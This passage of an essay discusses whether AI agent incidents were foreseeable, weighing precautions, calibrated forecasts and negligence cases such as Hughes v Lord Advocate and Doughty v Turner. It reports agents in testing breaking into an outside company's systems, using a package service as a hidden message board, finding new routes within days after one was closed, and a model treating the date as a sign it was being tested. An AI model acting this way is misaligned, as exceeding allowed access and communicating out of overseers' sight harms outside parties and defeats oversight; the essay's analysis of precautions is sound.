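Before the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic knew that models sometimes cheat, or cause harm, to complete a task. They did not foresee when or where this would lead to a break-in, or what form it would take. Neither company expected agents to use a package service as a message board, or a model to treat the year 2026 as evidence that it was in a simulation.

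Developers can take some precautions knowing only the type of failure to expect. They can check that each task is solvable, tell agents which systems are off limits, and have a monitor stop any run that accesses one. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take all three precautions. These can help whatever route an agent takes. Closing one known route doesn't stop agents from finding another, as OpenAI's agents did within about two days.

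But a type of failure can be so broad that predicting it is of little use, because anyone who warns that a model may misbehave will eventually be right. A more useful forecast might give a 5% chance that an agent in internal testing will enter another company's systems in the next three months. After enough forecasts like this, anyone could measure the forecaster's accuracy with a Brier score. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT are specific enough to check this way, unlike the general warnings about cheating.

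Liability for negligence generally requires that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The House of Lords applied this rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion that followed burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable. The rule exists because negligence means failing to take reasonable precautions against a risk, and guarding the lamps would have protected the boy from burns however they were caused. Also, if injured people had to prove that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, few would win, because the details of an accident are almost always unexpected.

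The outcome can still depend on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid, reacted chemically and caused an eruption that burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost. A court could describe the Hugging Face incident broadly, as agents in a test breaking into an outside system, or narrowly, as hundreds of agents cooperating through unknown software flaws. The broad description would make the harm much easier to call foreseeable.
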